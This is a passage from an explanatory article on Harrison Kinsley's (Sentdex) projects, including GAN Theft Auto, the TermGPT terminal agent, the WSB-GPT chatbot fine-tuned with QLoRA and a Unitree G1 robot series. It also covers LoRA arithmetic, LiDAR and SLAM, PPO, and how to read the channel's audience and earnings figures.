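In *GAN Theft Auto is a neural network's attempt to recreate GTA5*, Jeffrey noted that another car skews to the right when the player taps its left rear corner. Head-on crashes were less realistic. In one test, an oncoming police car split in two just as it was about to hit the player's car.

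The difference is probably due to how often each thing appeared in the training data. The car's shadow is in nearly every frame, so the discriminator could easily reject a picture without one. Head-on crashes are rare in a recording, and each one looks different. Kinsley told viewers that he would have liked to have more examples of collisions and to find out how much of the map the network could handle, but the computer was on loan and he ran out of time.

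"The neural network is the entire game," Kinsley said in the video. That is a fair description of how the program works if it includes the sharpening network, but the program generates only a short drive with no missions and nowhere else to go. Jeffrey called it more of a tech demo than a game, and GAMINGbible called it interesting but ultimately useless. Kim and colleagues, however, saw a practical use for the method in building simulators where robots can practice, since detailed ones take experts a very long time to write by hand. Such a simulator would have to get crashes right, and GAN Theft Auto handled those worst.

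Kinsley and Kukieła published the code, a trained model and a sample of the data, but said they could not share the data-collection scripts. Engadget reported that most computers should be able to run the demo, though the documentation lists an Nvidia graphics processor as a requirement. By June 2024 the repository had 841 stars and 70 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms, far fewer than the code for Charles. The hardware requirement and the missing scripts may be part of the reason, since viewers could not easily repeat the whole project as they could with Charles.

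Other researchers have continued to work on generated games. *Position* (2025) calls for the next generation of game engines to be built on "interactive generative video". It cites GameGAN and DriveGAN, a 2021 driving simulator by four of the GameGAN researchers.

Kinsley told Eurogamer that he and Kukieła were more interested in modeling the real world next, but that they might do more with *GTA 5* because experiments go faster there than in real life.

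## Language models, a humanoid robot and the channel's reach, 2022 to 2026

Kinsley returned to *Grand Theft Auto V* in 2022, and by then he was also publishing code for large language models. SourcePulse, an index of open-source software, lists a repository of his, BLOOM_Examples, from about that year. BLOOM is a language model that an international group of researchers released in July 2022 for anyone to download. Its 176 billion weights take up about 352 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than a home computer's graphics processor can hold.

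OpenAI's models were easier to use because they run on the company's computers, and a short script can send them text and get an answer. Kinsley used one of them, GPT-3.5, to run GPT-Journey, a game told in text and images. The model keeps nothing between requests, so a game like this has to send the story so far with each new move. The written story represents the state of the game, as a list of numbers did in GAN Theft Auto.

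GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, came out in March 2023, and Kinsley made an hour-long video about OpenAI's technical report on it and a Microsoft paper that described "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in the model. The directory Class Central lists the video as *Sparks of AGI*, with chapters on exam results, programming, privacy, false statements and the model's trouble with planning. The listing's summary mentions an acceleration toward general intelligence, but that is the directory's wording and doesn't show what Kinsley himself expects.

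### TermGPT

Kinsley's next program, TermGPT, was a simple early version of what programmers now call a coding agent. He explained it in the Sentdex video *Giving LLMs like GPT-4 the ability to plan and execute terminal commands*. The user types a request, such as one for a chart of the prices in a file, and TermGPT uses GPT-4 to plan a series of terminal commands to carry it out. These are typed instructions that create files, install software and run programs. They can also read websites, or write new code and then run it. TermGPT lists the commands in bold red, and the user decides whether to run them.

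The red list protects only users who understand the commands. Someone who asks for commands because they don't know them may not notice one that deletes the wrong folder. Writing the whole list in advance also causes trouble if an early command has an unexpected result, because the later ones were written as if it would work.

Kinsley wanted TermGPT to need less technical input. Users had to type a special option and a file's name to have it read the file, and he hoped the model could work out which files it needed. But his first goal in mid-2023 was to find "an open source model that can yield similar performance to GPT-4" at this kind of task.

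Kinsley created the repository on 3 June 2023 and last changed it on 20 July, according to its Ecosyste.ms page. By August 2024 it had 403 stars and 95 forks, about a tenth as many as the code for Charles. It appears on two published lists of language-model tools, one in Chinese.

### A chatbot from r/wallstreetbets

Two days before that last change, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download and train further. Training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning. Kinsley made a chatbot, WSB-GPT, by fine-tuning versions of Llama 2 Chat on comments from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where amateurs swap jokes and stories about risky trades. The chatbot produced opinions about stocks, which he had built a website to measure about a decade earlier.

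Kinsley wanted to make a fun chatbot with "a little more character" and learn a fine-tuning method called QLoRA, according to Sentdex's *Model Card for WSB-GPT-13B*, which covers the 13-billion-weight version. He didn't mean anyone to trade on the chatbot's advice. The comments used to train it date from roughly 2017 and 2018.

Kinsley's first Reddit chatbot, from about that time, had to learn English from the comments, and he wrote in a post on sentdex that he expected to be training it "for a while". Llama 2 could already write English and hold a conversation, so the new examples mainly had to change how it talked.

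The training took only a few hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-center processor that the cloud company Lambda Labs provided, but Kinsley needed days to learn how to make the tools work together. He thanked another programmer for answering his "silly questions" about QLoRA.

### How QLoRA works

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model takes much more memory than running it, because the training program stores several extra numbers for each weight. FinLoRA, a project on fine-tuning language models for finance, reports a requirement of more than 780 gigabytes for a model with 65 billion weights, or about 12 bytes per weight. At that rate, a model with 13 billion weights would need 156 gigabytes, and Kinsley's H100 had 80.

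QLoRA builds on an earlier method, LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Many of the weights in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 are in matrices (grids of numbers) with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million numbers each. Correcting every number requires a second matrix of the same size, which LoRA produces by multiplying two much thinner matrices.

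With three rows and three columns, for example, the correction could come from the column (1, 2, −1) and the row (0.1, 0, 0.3). Multiplying each number in the column by the whole row gives three rows:

(0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (−0.1, 0, −0.3)

The six numbers in the two thin matrices produce all nine numbers in the correction. But every row of the correction is a multiple of the same three numbers, which limits the changes it can make to the matrix. A higher rank, meaning more columns in the first thin matrix and more rows in the second, allows more varied corrections but leaves more numbers to train. The table shows how many for one of Llama 2's large matrices.

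| Rank | Numbers to train | Share of the original 26.2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 81,920 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 163,840 | 0.6% |
| 64 | 655,360 | 2.5% |
| 256 | 2,621,440 | 10% |

Kinsley did not give the LoRA rank he used. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used deep learning library, reports that LoRA performs about as well as training all of a model's weights.

The original weights still have to be in memory, but QLoRA (the "Q" stands for "quantized") stores each one in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Llama 2's 13 billion weights then take up 6.5 gigabytes instead of 26.

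Training the rounded weights directly would not work well, because each training step is small. In the earlier example of a single neuron, one step moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.185. If the levels are 0.1 apart, 0.185 rounds back to 0.2 and the step has no effect. QLoRA therefore adjusts only the thin matrices, which it stores more precisely. It still uses the rounded weights to calculate the model's output and how each number in the thin matrices affects the loss.

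FinLoRA reports that this brings the memory for the 65-billion model below 48 gigabytes with no loss of quality. Scaling that down to Kinsley's model gives less than 10 gigabytes, though long examples or large batches would add to that. So he probably could have trained it on a good gaming computer, and the H100 mainly saved him time. His viewers could therefore try the method without a sponsor. Kinsley published no test scores for WSB-GPT, so it can't be used to check the claim about quality.

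After training, a programmer can multiply the thin matrices together and add the result to the original weights, so the finished model runs no slower than the original. Kinsley credited three other programmers for the code that did this. He published both the model and the comments he had trained it on.

### Getting the chatbot to stop

In Kinsley's sample exchange, the user asks how the stock market works. The model answers, "You sell when you are up and buy when you are down." The reply sounds like a forum comment and gives trading advice instead of answering the question. Kinsley chose the example, so it may not be typical.

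WSB-GPT also kept writing after it had answered the question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally produces a special end token when it has finished. Kinsley could never get WSB-GPT to produce Llama's usual end token, so he ended each training example with a line containing the word "END", which the model did learn to write. His sample code lets the model write until the question and answer together reach 128 tokens, then removes everything from the first "END" on.

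This works, but the computer may spend most of its time generating text that nobody will see. Kinsley called it less than ideal and said he might fix it someday. He didn't identify the cause, but a common one is a training program that leaves the end token out of the loss calculation, so the model isn't trained to produce it.

Kinsley warned that the model could be offensive and was not for all audiences. It tended to use at least three words that had been popular on the forum but that people elsewhere frown on much more. He was undecided about whether to remove them from the training data, replace them or leave them in. Even if he replaced them, the model would still learn from the insults around them. He also didn't know how the fine-tuning had affected Llama 2's ability in other languages, and asked users to tell him.

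### Programming a humanoid robot

In 2021 Kinsley said that he and Kukieła wanted to model the real world next. In 2025 he began a video series on programming the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. He used the G1 Edu, a version for people who want to write their own software. In the first video he unpacked the robot, set it up and started to program it. Unitree provides a Python library for the robot, so viewers could follow the code without learning another language.

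The second video covered better control of the robot, along with LiDAR and SLAM. LiDAR measures distance by timing a laser pulse. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 20 nanoseconds has traveled 6 meters, to an object 3 meters away and back. Charles had no such sensor and had to estimate distances from the picture.

SLAM, short for simultaneous localization and mapping, builds a map from such measurements while keeping track of where the robot is on it. Each task depends on the other. Suppose the robot is 3 meters from a wall and takes steps that should bring it one meter closer. The wall should now be 2 meters away, but the LiDAR measures 2.1. Either the robot's feet slipped and it moved only 90 centimeters, or the first measurement was slightly off. One reading isn't enough to tell which, but if everything else in front of the robot is also 10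 centimeters farther away than expected, the robot probably slipped. The program looks for the position and map that best fit all the readings.

By the fifth video, Kinsley was using reinforcement learning to control the robot's arms, according to Vibe YouTube's short summary, *sentdex*. The Q-learning in his older tutorials needs an estimate for every possible action, which is practical for a car with three choices, but an arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has 10 million.

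For the G1 he used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a network to choose the movements directly. The network tries slightly random movements, and training makes each one more or less likely in that situation depending on whether it earned more or less reward than expected. PPO also limits how much the network can gain from changing a movement's probability in one update. With a common setting of 20 percent, if a movement starts with a probability of 0.10, training stops rewarding further increases once the probability passes 0.12. This helps prevent a few lucky attempts from undoing what the network has already learned.

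A programmer still has to choose the reward. To teach the arm to reach for a cup, the programmer might subtract points based on the hand's distance from it, but the network may then learn to knock the cup over on the way. Kinsley had run into this kind of problem with the crash penalty in the Carla simulator. Because a real robot arm can hit a person or break itself, programmers usually do most of this training in simulation. Vibe YouTube gives no success rate for the arm but reports that the code and documentation are on GitHub.

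### What the audience figures measure

On 10 May 2025 the channel had 1.41 million subscribers, about 1,260 videos and 117.8 million views, according to vidIQ. That is about 11 times as many subscribers as Amazon counted when it promoted the Alexa series.

Many people never unsubscribe from channels they stopped watching years ago, so recent views are a better guide to the current audience than the subscriber count. The channel had about 327,000 views in the 30 days to 10 May, or nearly 11,000 a day. Even if every view had come from a different subscriber, fewer than 1 in 100 subscribers would have watched on an average day. Daily views also vary a lot, rising from about 5,000 on 26 April to more than 18,000 the next day, probably because of a new video.

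vidIQ reported a monthly gain of 0.71 percent in subscribers, but the true gain could have been much smaller. The public count is rounded to the nearest ten thousand or so, and vidIQ's daily table shows no change for 29 days and then a gain of 10,000 on the last day, when the count passed a rounding threshold.

The total averages about 93,000 views per video, though a popular introduction can have many times more than part 12 of a series. A view may come from someone trying a lesson for the third time or leaving after a minute. These numbers don't measure how many people learned to program, and they leave out those who read pythonprogramming.net or the book without watching the videos. Some of the lessons are also out of date. Kinsley wrote in about 2018 that his series on the basics of Python 3 was getting old, and that he wanted to remake it with more projects and fewer toy problems.

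Stars and forks come closer to measuring use, since a programmer who forks a repository at least has a copy to work on. Class Central's listing of Kinsley's videos alongside university courses shows only that the videos are easy to find.

### Paying for free videos

Kinsley doesn't charge for his videos. Around 2020, YouTube mistakenly labeled one "members only", and he told viewers that his opinion hadn't changed and his channel would have no such content. People can pay for a channel membership to support the work. He also asks for donations by PayPal and bitcoin, and links to the textbook in the video descriptions.

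vidIQ estimated the channel's earnings at $1,600 to $4,800 a month. Its daily figures come to about $5 to $15 per thousand views every day, so it seems to have multiplied the views by a fixed rate without any information about Kinsley's actual income. An estimate made that way cannot include book sales, donations or sponsorship.

Companies have also covered some of the projects' costs by providing computers, as Nvidia did for GAN Theft Auto and Lambda Labs did for WSB-GPT. Around 2021, Kinsley similarly invited his viewers to run their own projects on a machine with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. The code and data had to be open source, and the program had to run straight from GitHub without fixes.
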